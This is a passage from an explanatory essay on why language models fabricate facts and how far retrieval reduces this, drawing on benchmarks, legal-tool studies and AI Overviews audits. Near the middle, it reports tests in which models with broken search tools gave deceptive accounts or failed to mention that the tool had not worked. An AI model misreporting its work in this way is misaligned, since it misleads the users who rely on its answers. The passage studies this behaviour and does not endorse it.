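If the model now mostly gives the true date, the false pages had been outweighing a date it could otherwise learn. If it mostly guesses, the false pages did cause the answer "1913", but ten accurate pages were too few to teach it the right one. If its answers barely change, it may have had a default guess that happened to match the guide, or the search may have missed pages that give the false date in other words. The original search results are the same in all three cases.

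The test's result also depends on what the developer removes. Deleting only the travel guide would leave 39 copies, and the model would probably still answer "1913". Even so, the guide would be the source of the error, because every other page took the date from it.

It also matters whether the false pages repeat the same error. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* describes small models trained on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59% of the probability it divided between that solution and the possible wrong ones. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49%, so the model did not favor the correct solution. Forty pages that each misprint the date differently would therefore probably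 do less damage than forty copies of the guide, though a search for wrong dates would find forty pages in both cases.

### Falsehoods that the model wrote itself

Even a complete search of the pretraining data can miss the source of a falsehood, because a model can also learn one from its own output during post-training. In one common form of post-training, the model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and a correct answer earns a reward. The reward makes the whole text more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, illustrate this with a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after reasoning that places the mountain in Arizona.

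Researchers trained six open models, including Olmo 3 7B Think, on factual questions. Between a quarter and just over half of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false statement. They turned these statements into multiple-choice questions and tested the models as training went on. Models became 4.8 percentage points more likely to choose a false statement after training had rewarded it, compared with 0.2 points for false statements they had made about questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had corrected itself later in the same reasoning.

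The effect is modest, and a model that chooses a false option on a test might not state it unprompted. But the model first makes up these falsehoods and then learns them. A search of the pretraining data would find no source for them, which would wrongly suggest that the model was still making them up. To trace them, a developer would have to save and search everything the model wrote during training.

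## How much does retrieval reduce fabrication?

The evidence for the fourth step of the argument, that supplying correct information will stop fabrication, comes mostly from comparing a chatbot's errors with its search tool on and off. Anyone can run this comparison, while few people can search a model's training data. But it counts all wrong answers, including those caused by recall failures and learned falsehoods, so a fall in errors overstates the fall in fabrication by an unknown amount.

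### The first evidence

Patrick Lewis and colleagues, who named retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, connected a text generator to an index of Wikipedia passages. They mainly measured how often its answers to factual questions matched a reference answer word for word. This is a weak measure of fabrication, because a model can fail to match either by declining to answer or by inventing an answer. They also asked people to compare quiz clues written with and without retrieval, and people more often judged the ones written with retrieval more factual.

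In 2021, Kurt Shuster and colleagues measured fabrication more directly by asking people to mark chatbot replies that contained made-up information. Chatbots that first retrieved Wikipedia passages produced substantially fewer of these replies.

*WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of the language model GPT-3 that searches the open web. This version repeated fewer common misconceptions than GPT-3 and seemed to make fewer other false statements. Its developers had also trained it on human demonstrations, so search may not account for all of the improvement. When prompted to be helpful, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of questions, whereas the searching system almost always tried to answer and sometimes quoted unreliable sources. Search can therefore replace a harmless refusal with a false answer, even if it reduces errors overall.

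### Short questions with one right answer

The largest gains come from short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, without web access, GPT-5 with thinking got 55% of SimpleQA questions right and 40% wrong, so it declined to answer about 5%. Fan and colleagues report that the model got 95.1% right with search. Wrong answers fell from 40% of the questions to at most 4.9%, a cut of at least 87%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark, since about 3% of its reference answers are probably wrong.

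Search raised accuracy more here than a newer model did. GPT-4o, released more than a year before GPT-5, got 44% right without the web, and a version built for search got 90% right.

SimpleQA is a favourable test for retrieval, though. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions, SimpleQA's creators chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4 and required a web page that supported each answer. The questions are therefore hard to answer from memory, and the answers are known to be online. Ordinary users ask many questions that a model can already answer, and some that no web page answers.

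In a more recent test, Braintrust (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI applications, gave four models 1,329 questions about current events, which are less likely to be covered in training data. Without search, the models' accuracy ranged from 2.80% (GLM-5.2) to 50.71% (GPT-5.6 Terra). When all four used You.com's search service, they scored between 79.20% and 84.82%.

With search, GLM-5.2's accuracy rose by at least 76 percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from nearly 48 points to less than six. How much a model had stored mattered much less once it could look things up. But accuracy doesn't distinguish invented answers from admissions of ignorance, so these figures don't show how many of the 97% of questions that GLM-5.2 failed to answer correctly without search received invented answers. Even with search, between 15 and 21% of the questions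 remained unsolved.

### A harder test with citations

Fan and colleagues built HALLUHARD because they considered tests like SimpleQA nearly solved for models that can search. The main benchmark has 950 opening questions in four fields:

- 250 legal questions, many from bar exams, such as whether a court should admit a witness's testimony about what a defendant said the night before a crime.
- 250 research questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30.
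- 250 medical questions based on published clinical guidelines.
- 200 programming questions, such as a request for five libraries in the language Scala that perform a particular task.

Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. In the later turns, the model being tested sees its own earlier answers and may build on a mistake. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references that models gave in the first turn reappeared later in the conversation.

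The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge, itself a language model with search, then checks the answer:

1. It splits each answer into separate claims with their citations. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues checked five claims per answer, from 100 conversations in each field except programming.
2. It searches for the cited source and, where necessary, opens the full text, including PDF files. It can search up to five times for each claim.
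3. It decides whether the source exists and is cited correctly, and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

The full text matters because a model can cite a real source and still invent a detail. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when its questions must have answers that do not change over time. Someone who only checked that the paper exists would have missed the error.

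Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks the whole of each response for packages, functions or options that do not exist. A response with even one invented function counts as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without search. The figures are hallucination rates in per cent:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
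|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

On average, search halved the rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. These are large reductions, but much smaller than the cut of at least 87% on SimpleQA. Search still helped more than thinking did. GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% with neither, and thinking lowered that by 5 percentage points and search by another 15.6.

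Two of the rates rose with search, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming, but the safer reading is that search made no measurable difference in either case. If every claim or response counts as independent, the standard error of the difference (roughly, the size of the change that chance alone tends to produce) is about 1.7 points for legal cases and 2.6 for programming. Claims from one conversation are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases also moved between 25.7 and 33.5% when the researchers varied how much it reasoned, and it was highest at the middle setting.

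Search can still help with law and programming. With it, Opus 4.5 improved by almost 12 points on legal cases, and GPT-5.2's rate on programming fell by half. The comparison includes only two models, so it is hard to separate the effect of the field from the effect of how each model uses its search tool. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini's search because their judge could not open the links it returned, and the open-weight models because those models' standard interfaces offered no search.

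### Invented references and unsupported content

The overall rate combines two failures that responded quite differently to search. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report them separately, again in per cent:

| | Reference does not exist or is wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
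| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Search removed about four-fifths of the bad references from both models. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that retrieval reduces fabrication, because an invented paper is fabrication in the strict sense. The result also fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that a model should consult a database for facts its weights have no room to store.

In Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a researcher named Asai says that GPT-5 also got many citations wrong when handling scientific literature without internet access. It made up or garbled 39% of them, half as many as GPT-4o.

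Retrieval did less to reduce claims that the cited source does not support. These fell by 65% for Opus 4.5 but by only 30% for GPT-5.2, which still cited sources that did not support its claims about half the time. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to papers published as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results.

An unsupported claim is also harder to classify, because the model may have invented it, misread the page, or remembered something true and attached the wrong source. HALLUHARD counts all three, so GPT-5.2's rate of 52.6% on research questions with search does not mean that over half of its claims were false. The judge also makes mistakes, and agreed with two human readers on 97% of decisions about references but only 88% of decisions about content.

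### Why the figures differ so much

Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5 models got about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, a test of long answers about people, places and general concepts. But GPT-5 with thinking got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong, and its hallucination rate on HALLUHARD was 64.8%. GPT-5 has no single hallucination rate, so the benefit of search depends heavily on which of these rates is the baseline.

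Difficulty explains much of the difference. LongFact's questions cover well-documented subjects, and according to Human Progress, GPT-5's error rate there was 0.8% with browsing, so almost no errors remained. HALLUHARD without search is much harder because the model has to remember a specific source and what it contains. Even a person who knew the subject well might fail at that without a library. Search can therefore improve the score far more, though part of the improvement is in citing sources rather than in knowing the subject.

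The error rate also depends on whether a test counts claims, answers or whole tasks. If 1% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim. Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were incorrect but 5.8% of responses contained a major error. A longer research task gives a model more chances to fail. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) tested systems that search the web on their own for many steps, and counted a task as hallucinated if the answer was unsupported or cited an invalid source. The best system, OpenAI Deep Research, failed this way on 23% of tasks, and every other system on at least 50%. All of these systems could search, so the results don't show how many errors search prevented.

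A different measure can reverse the ranking of models. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats average hallucination rates that the news site Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation: 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with a lower rate for GPT-5.2 when it could browse. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 by this measure but worse in the figures from Aigazine, where 1.5% of its claims were incorrect, against 1.1% for GPT-5, and 8.8% of its responses contained major errors, against 7.3%.

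Retrieval also appears to reduce fabrication most in models that guess most often instead of abstaining. On SimpleQA without web access, o4-mini, which rarely abstains, got 75% of the questions wrong, and GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, got 26% wrong. Suppose search let both models answer 95% of the questions correctly and they got the rest wrong. Search would then have removed 70 wrong answers per hundred questions from o4-mini but only 21 from GPT-5-mini, even though both used the same search tool and reached the same accuracy.

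Which model does better also depends on the denominator. GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 26% of all the questions, compared with 40% for the full-size model. But of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5-mini got 54% wrong and the full-size model 42%. HALLUHARD's rates are closer to the second measure, because they cover only claims the model made. An unanswered question adds no claims, so these rates don't show how many questions a model declined to answer.

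Some figures with a similar label measure something else. The 20% correction rate found by Kim and colleagues, for instance, is a poor guide to web search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which the new model scored 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 12.2%. The benchmark probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities rather than how accurate it is about facts in general. Elsewhere, the announcement describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely to misrepresent its capabilities, which is about the same ratio as between the two benchmark scores.

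OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported an error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to errors, and it does not report results with and without search separately. The improvement could come from better stored knowledge, better use of search or more willingness to admit ignorance.

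Developers need to know whether training or retrieval reduced the errors, because ChatGPT browses by default but many programs that use OpenAI's models do not. OpenAI tested GPT-5's long answers both with and without browsing, and GPT-5 with thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than the older o3 in both conditions. Training had therefore reduced errors a great deal even without retrieval.

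### Where search helps most and least

Search helps most when a model cannot produce a specific fact that a web page states outright, such as a date, a name, a recent event or citation details. If a local newspaper's website gives the opening date of the Velmore Bridge, the model only needs to find the page and copy the date.

Newer models are good at finding information. On BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find facts that take persistent searching, OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are more recent than the models in the HALLUHARD comparison, so that comparison's rates of 30 and 38% may well be out of date. But BrowseComp rewards a short correct answer, so a high score does not show that every sentence of a long report matches its sources.

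Fan and colleagues expect obscure facts to remain the harder problem, because new ones keep appearing. They think more computing time and closer reading of sources could reduce errors in detailed, cited answers. Braintrust's results give some reason to be more optimistic about new facts, since models that knew very little about current events did well once they could search. But news is widely reported, while some obscure facts, such as the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery, may not be online.

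The gain is smaller when the answer requires more than finding a fact. A model can look up the rule on hearsay, but it still has to decide whether the rule keeps out a particular witness's testimony. A programmer may need a function with several options that work together, and a page confirming that the function exists does not show how to call it. In HALLUHARD's programming questions, models made up functions or their options more often than packages. The gain is also small on well-documented topics, because models make few errors there even without retrieval.

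Search helps least when it returns nothing, and the outcome then depends on whether the model reports the failure. OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5 with browsing tools that were disabled or returned error messages. It classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of those from GPT-5 with thinking, which it had rewarded during training for reporting that it could not complete a task. A similar test gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a task that normally needs search, but no working search tool. Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

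## Why do models still fabricate after retrieving documents?

With search switched on, the two models in the HALLUHARD comparison still had average hallucination rates of 30 and 38%. Suppose that a user asks a model with a search tool when the Velmore Bridge opened, and it answers "1924" instead of 1931. There are four places to look for the fault:

- The model never searched.
- No page in the collection gives the date, or the search missed the page that does.
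- The search returned a page about the bridge, but without the opening date.
- The page gives 1931, and the model misread it or added something of its own.

Only an error of the last kind counts directly against the fourth step of the argument, that supplying correct information will stop fabrication. In the other cases, the model didn't receive the correct information. Those errors still matter to anyone who runs such a system, because the user gets the same wrong date.

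A record of what the system searched for and received is enough to classify many errors. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that write notes on past conversations and search those notes later, and traced each error to the earliest stage that failed. When the conversation contained the answer, 63.8% of the errors arose at retrieval. When it did not, and the assistant should have abstained, 97.7% of the errors arose before retrieval, when the assistant stored unsupported or overgeneralised statements in its notes.

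Researchers can also control which passages the model receives. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test with four conditions. The model receives five passages from the correct source, three from that source and two replacements, five replacements, or no passages. The replacements ranked highly in the search but lacked the answer. With two replacements, exact matches among the questions that the small models answered fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%, so some irrelevant text did little harm in this test as long as the answer was also present.

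### The model never searches

A basic retrieval system runs a search for every question. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer "agentic" systems, in which the model decides at each step whether to search, reason further or stop and answer. If it stops before searching, the answer comes from its weights alone.

The decision whether to search probably depends on the same internal signals that, as Nguyen and colleagues found, often favour answering when information is missing. A model with a strong default guess of "1924" may not look the date up. To test for this, a developer can check the log for a search and, if there was none, ask again with a search forced. If the model then gives the correct date, "1931", the decision not to search caused the error.

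### The document does not exist, or the search misses it

A search by meaning always returns the closest passages, however poor the match. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. The text of the case uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther, which probably made it look like a close match to the query.

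Sometimes the needed document does not exist yet. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) builds a test from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*. Its collection stops at 31 March 2025, and 300 of its 1,000 questions are about things documented only on later pages. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the collection covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

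Gemma 4 31B noted which materials the passages listed and responded that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and so provided zero points. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, made up a value of eight. Thakur and colleagues count only Gemma's response as a correct abstention. Qwen's answer is also unsupported, because an item can exist without appearing in an old collection.

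The search can miss a document even when it is in the collection. For the 700 questions that the *Minecraft* collection could answer, the standard search put the target passage among its five results 91% of the time. Giving the model the correct passage directly tests for this failure. If the model then answers correctly, either the search missed the passage or the collection lacked it, and searching the collection for the passage's exact words will show which.

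Ganesh and colleagues, who found that models often change their answers when the prompt changes, also report that retrieval reduces overall error rates but adds a new source of inconsistency, because the search is itself sensitive to wording. "When did the Velmore Bridge open?" and "How old is the Velmore Bridge?" have different embeddings, so they may retrieve different pages. This complicates the consistency tests described earlier, because a model with search may give inconsistent answers when it retrieves different pages, even if it would answer consistently from any one of them. A researcher can separate the two effects by keeping the passages fixed while rewording the question.

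When retrieval misses the right document, models sometimes decline to answer instead of fabricating. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that, in tests of a research assistant, models tended to conclude that a requested value was unavailable and decline when the five retrieved abstracts lacked it, although they could answer some of the same questions from memory when given no abstracts. All three models did worse with this simple form of retrieval than with none. One of them failed for a different reason, ending its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

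### Passages on the right subject that lack the answer

A page about the widening of the Velmore Bridge is relevant to a question about the bridge's opening but doesn't help answer it, so relevance is the wrong thing to measure. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a better test in *Sufficient Context*. Passages give sufficient context for a question if there is a plausible answer given the information in them. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a date for a question that asks when.

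Context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. The travel guide that dates the opening to 1913 is sufficient because a reader could answer from it. A system can therefore check for sufficiency without already knowing the right answer. Passages are insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if they leave the reader to guess a connection. For example, passages stating that Bob's mother was born in New York do not settle where Bob was born unless they add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

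Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions by hand according to whether the passages supplied with them were sufficient to answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with their labels 93% of the time. They then used it to label about 1,450 questions from three standard collections. It labelled the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions from MuSiQue, a collection in which each question requires several facts.

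Several of their results are relevant to the fourth step. When the passages were insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They also answered 35 to 62% of these questions correctly, partly from memory, partly by luck on yes-or-no questions, and partly because a passage supplied some of the missing information and the model could supply the rest. Even when the passages were sufficient, models made errors, usually more often than they abstained.

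Retrieval also made the models abstain less:

| | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any supporting text may raise a model's confidence. But abstaining less is not a fault in itself, since all of these questions had answers. Overall accuracy rose with retrieval, so many of the lost abstentions must have become correct answers. Gemini declined every question without documents, so it could not have abstained more with them. Chen and colleagues quote a more worrying figure from Joren and colleagues' work, a rise in wrong answers from 10.2% without documents to 66.1% with insufficient ones. That comparison may exaggerate the effect if the questions with insufficient passages were harder.

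The *Minecraft* test avoids this problem because it measures abstention only on questions that neither the collection nor, as far as the researchers could establish, the model's training data could answer. On these questions the result reverses, with one round of retrieval significantly raising the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting. Gemma's reply about horse armor suggests that retrieval helps because the model can check a list of four materials and find that copper is missing, while a model working from memory has no such list.

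More elaborate retrieval undid part of the gain. Thakur and colleagues let the models judge whether their passages were sufficient and request up to two more rounds of search. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 combinations, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five, rewriting the query, and reordering the results each lowered abstention too. Neither larger nor newer models abstained more reliably.

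Whether retrieval makes models abstain less depends on the questions and on how much the system retrieves. I give the *Minecraft* result more weight for current systems because it covers 27 models and isolates the cases where abstaining is right, but the test is narrow, with only one game and one wiki.

Telling the model to abstain only partly solves the problem. Chen and colleagues instructed twelve models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages. The more cautious ones also refused questions they should have answered. Qwen3-14B, for example, answered 41% of the unanswerable questions and refused 27% of the answerable ones.

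To isolate this failure, Chen and colleagues keep the question and the number of passages the same but swap one necessary passage for a related one. For example, a model asked when the director of *Parasite* was born might get one passage that names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another that gives his birth year, 1969. Replacing the second with a passage about an award the film won removes the year but keeps every passage about *Parasite*. A model that still answers "1969" must be using its memory, and one that gives another year is making it up.

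### When part of the answer is there

A passage with partial information may be worse than one with none. *CLADE* (2026) compares two kinds of accurate passage that lack the exact answer to a biomedical question. One kind names the broader family the answer belongs to, such as a group of diseases, and the other does not. On 856 questions, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters abstained 13.8 percentage points less often when the passage named the family. By analogy, a page that places the Velmore Bridge "between the wars" could make a model more likely to invent an exact year than a page with no hint of the date.

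Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, studied questions that require a chain of facts. To answer a question such as "In which country was the teacher of the Velmore Bridge's engineer born?", a model would need to identify the engineer, then the teacher, then the teacher's country of birth. Lathkar took 160 such three-step questions from MuSiQue and gave Claude Sonnet the retrieved passages plus none, one, two or all three of the correct facts.

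| Correct facts added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.613 |
| One | 0.656 |
| Two | 0.595 |
| Three | 0.536 |

The score measures how well the model's confident wording predicts that a more elaborate retrieval system would have answered better. It is not a rate, although Lathkar describes its first rise as an increase in the rate of confident wrong answers. Given one question where the more elaborate system would have done better and one where it would not, the score is the chance that the model sounded more confident on the first. A score of 0.5 means the model's confidence is uninformative, and a higher score means it is misleading.

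The proposed explanation is that one confirmed fact commits the model to an answer. Once it has the engineer's name, it fills in the teacher and the country from memory, in the same fluent style as the fact it was given. When it has all three facts, it has nothing left to fill in, and the score falls back to near chance. When Lathkar supplied one fact without any retrieved passages, the score was only 0.534, so the effect seems to require both a supplied fact and retrieved passages.

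The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is small, and the reported significance levels do not show that one fact made things worse than none, because they compare each score with 0.5. With 160 questions, the standard error of each score is roughly 0.04 or more, about the size of the rise, although using the same questions each time makes the comparison somewhat more precise. A smaller Claude model peaked at two facts instead of one, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no rise at one fact. There is stronger evidence that confidence was misleading until the model had nearly everything it needed.

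If the effect is real, it is a problem for systems that search in several rounds, because after one successful round on a three-step question they have exactly one fact. The effect could explain why models abstained less after repeated searches in the *Minecraft* test, but Thakur and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Most of these tests require the model to either answer a whole question or abstain from it. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions that the documents cover only in part, where the model should answer one part and abstain on the other. For example, if a user asks when a bridge opened and what it cost, and the retrieved page gives only the date, the model should give the date and say that the page doesn't include the cost.

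### The answer is there and the model gets it wrong

As in the test for a failed search, someone gives the model a passage containing the answer, but here the model still gets it wrong. Joren and colleagues found such errors in every model they examined. Some were not really the model's fault, because the passage contradicted the benchmark's reference answer. In others, the model had the necessary facts but failed to combine them or do the arithmetic. The researchers could not determine the cause of many of the errors.

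Misreading a source and embellishing it are different errors, and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of many search results, have made both. One overview misread a correct page and described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, although according to the page the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another overview, responding to the parent of a child who had bumped their head, recommended keeping the child awake, advice that none of the cited pages gave. If the model made up that advice, it is fabrication in the strict sense, but the model may equally have repeated common advice from its training data.

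Legal tools make subtler reading errors. A court's opinion usually sets out each side's arguments before giving the decision, so it can include a statement that the court goes on to reject. Lexis+ AI cited a real Missouri case for a law against camping on state land and took its wording from the opinion, but the court had struck the law down in that case.

### How often this happens in legal research tools

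Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in spring 2024 with 202 questions, including bar exam questions, points on which courts disagree, and questions with false premises. They counted a response as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. GPT-4, working without documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions.

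Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, but the comparison is less favourable than it looks. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to 62% of the questions, since it could search only articles by its own lawyers. When it and the Westlaw tool did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers had also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate. Westlaw's answers, however, were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for at least one error.

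LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents, as the link to *Luther v. Locke* did. They consider errors that cite a real case potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the case to notice them.

These rates describe products from 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests, and the underlying models have improved a lot since, so the study is better evidence of how retrieval fails in law than of how often it fails now.

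### How often this happens in Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending searches to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They had a language model split these into individual claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%.

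The true rate may be lower. The researchers could not read cited posts and videos on social media. If those sources backed every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers captured them, which made accurate forecasts look unsupported.

For harder questions the rate appears much higher. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. After correcting for their automatic checker's errors, they estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them (plausible range 45 to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

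Health's poor result here is surprising, because it was the best-supported topic in the study by Xu and colleagues, at 94.8%. But that figure comes from only 74 overviews of trending searches, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used long questions, averaging 44 words, that were written to test medical chatbots. The two teams also used different checkers. The health study's checker was stricter than human readers, and the correction for this is uncertain. The gap probably reflects differences in both the questions and the measurement.

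An "unsupported" claim in either study may still be true. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against criteria written by doctors and found no relationship between how well the sources supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. The overviews that cited nothing, about 9% of the total, scored about as well as the rest.

One explanation is that Google's Gemini model writes largely from its weights and the system then attaches pages that roughly match. If so, most of the information did not come from the retrieved documents, and the overviews are weak evidence of how well retrieval prevents fabrication. But Agnoli and colleagues also considered other explanations, such as outdated web pages, and could not determine which was correct. To find out, one would need to run the same questions through Gemini without retrieval.

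### Checking before the model answers

A system can check whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before generating an answer. The check by Chen and colleagues combines three measurements: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the whole set to be sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, versus 78.4% for a leading commercial model. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, less time than any of the twelve models needed to generate a short answer.

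When the system finds a gap, it could search again or abstain. Models answer many such questions correctly anyway, so abstaining every time would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was correct, and let the model answer only when the combined score was high enough. The share of correct answers among those it gave rose by 2 to 10%, but some questions went unanswered, and on one collection the label didn't help one of the models. The researchers also trained models to say "I don't know", but these models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

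### Repairing the answer afterwards

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested ways to handle unsupported claims after a model has written them. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. The system split these into 7,926 claims, and a second model, the verifier, compared each claim with the source. The system then tried three repairs.

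One answer stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed the whole claim, substitution replaced it with the source's own statement about the 15 years, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

All three repairs helped, and deletion helped most. According to one of the three language models that judged the results, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from about 94% to 54% with deletion and to 65% with rewriting. The other two judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the size of the effect varied. One judge flagged unsupported content in almost every answer, repaired or not, and by its ratings deletion reduced the share by only about four percentage points. Deletion also removed more text, keeping only 64.3% of it compared with 80.1% for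 rewriting.

The main drawback is damage to good answers. Of the claims the verifier flagged, human annotators had marked only 40% as unsupported, so the system edited 83.5% of the answers that people had judged clean. Some edits also ruined the meaning. In a restaurant review, substitution replaced a sentence about the atmosphere with one about the menu, and the text still counted as retained. The detector also missed 203 faulty answers, which went unrepaired.

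Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a system can score better on such tests simply by deleting more. They did not measure whether readers found the repaired answers useful. These repairs also draw only on documents the system has already retrieved. If none of them gives the opening date of the Velmore Bridge, the best possible repair is an answer without a date.

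## What happens when a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned?

Retrieval has a harder job when the model already has an answer. A model that learned from the travel guide that the Velmore Bridge opened in 1913 has no gap to fill. If a search returns the town history, which gives the correct date of 1931, the model has to choose between the page and its memory. The sixth step of the argument, that learned falsehoods require clean training data, depends on how reliably the page wins. But the page can also be wrong when the model is right:

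| | The page gives 1931 (right) | The page gives 1913 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **The model learned 1913** | Trusting the page corrects the error | Neither source has the right date |
| **The model learned 1931** | The sources agree | Trusting the page creates an error |

A model that always follows retrieved documents over what it learned will correct its errors when the search finds an accurate page, but it will also replace correct answers with false ones when the page is wrong.

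In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for treating agitation. Without a document, the model answered 20 mg, although the reference answer was 30 mg. When given the page with the correct dose, it answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the dose on the page to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, the model answered 20 mg again.

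### What each rule costs

Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly from memory, the search finds a page with the right answer to 90, and the two kinds of error are independent. Memory and the page are both right on 63 questions, only the page is right on 27, only memory is right on 7, and neither is right on 3. Always using the page's answer gives 90 correct answers, compared with 70 from memory alone.

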